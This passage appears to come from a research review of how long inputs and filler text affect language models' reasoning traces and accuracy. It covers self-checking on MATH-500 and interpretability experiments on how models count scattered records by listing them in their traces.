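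Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning traces, lost accuracy even though its replies grew slightly. When filler was added to MATH-500 problems, its replies went from 1,522 to 1,635 tokens. Its score fell from 95.5% to 93.1%, about as much as the Olmo reasoning models' scores did.

Shorter checking explains part of the loss. Filler made Qwen3-32B end the same traces sooner, and a re-check without filler recovered most of Gemma's loss. Most of Qwen3.5-27B's loss remains unexplained, as does the loss in the Olmo models with normal-length replies. Filler may cause more mistakes before the first answer, or make the model worse at using its own earlier steps. The second possibility fits Whitecross and Rahimi's finding that models copy less reliably after reasoning.

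To test directly whether reduced checking causes the loss in accuracy, researchers could take gpt-oss-120b's traces for the problems without filler, stop each one after as much checking as the model does with filler, and ask for an answer. If accuracy fell from 73.8% to about 64%, the missing checks would account for the whole loss. If it stayed above 70%, most of the loss would have another cause.

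### How written steps carry a running count

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) traces the effect inside a model, which *Reasoning Shift* does not, though it uses a simpler task. Its results help to explain what a model loses when it writes less. The researchers scattered up to 20 records, such as a line giving Seoul a score of 86 in a city audit, through essays by Paul Graham. The model had to count the records, either immediately or after writing a reasoning trace.

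When models answered immediately, their median accuracy on passages of only 1,000 tokens was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with 20. Writing a reasoning trace first raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in the 12 comparisons, over lengths from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

The researchers then examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answered immediately, the attention heads that locate records spread their attention over all the records. When the models wrote a reasoning trace, they listed the records one by one, and just before each item certain heads concentrated on the next record in the input. Switching those heads off raised the rate of failure to write the correct next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and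 7 points.

The model also uses the written list to track its position in the records. The researchers used traces without item numbers so that the models could not read the count from the text. They copied the internal state from one item, say the sixth, into the item before it. The model then tended to skip a record and write the seventh next instead of the sixth. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. When the researchers copied the item's own state back into it instead, the skip never happened with Qwen and happened twice with Gemma. After a skip, the models almost always continued with the correct next record without further intervention.

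The copied state contains the city's name as well as any count, so the models may have been continuing from the last city instead of from a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the part of the model that adds one to the count.

Another experiment shows that by the time a model gives its final total, it depends on the list in its trace and hardly at all on the original records. Once the trace was complete, the researchers erased the models' internal representations of the input records. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they erased the representations of the trace instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. If the list is missing a record, the model is unlikely to detect the omission unless it searches the input again.

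Long inputs make each of these searches less reliable. If each search fails independently with probability γ at a given input length, the chance of counting *N* records correctly is (1 − γ)<sup>*N*</sup>, as with finding several premises.

A version of the formula that allows for some errors unrelated to *N* fitted the median results well for inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, with γ rising roughly in line with length. Its predictions were poor for inputs of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, with a typical error of 44 points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. The researchers inferred γ from final answers, so γ also reflects mistakes unrelated to search, such as replies that ran out of space.

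Long inputs can lengthen a reasoning trace as well as shorten it. With a single record in 100,000 tokens of input, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 trials when it answered at once, but in only 14 of 30 when it reasoned first. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, the trace ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, usually repeating the same phrases. This run did not use YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window. In a run that did, reasoning gave a higher average than answering at once at every input length.

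The counting results suggest that skipping a written step could cause errors on a problem like Mrs. Lim's milk sales, whose numbers are scattered through a long file. The model may find a number as it writes the step, and it keeps the result in the trace. The older models that Levy and colleagues tested left key facts out of their traces more often as inputs grew, and their answers were wrong more often when those facts were missing.

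The olympiad problems differ because their premises are all together and, at least on MATH-500, the reasoning the model leaves out is mostly checking. Shan and colleagues asked their models not to repeat or restart their reasoning and left self-checks out of the analysis, so their experiments do not measure how much a second pass through the records helps. Rodionov did not scatter the premises, which would show whether filler also makes a model skip the steps that find them.
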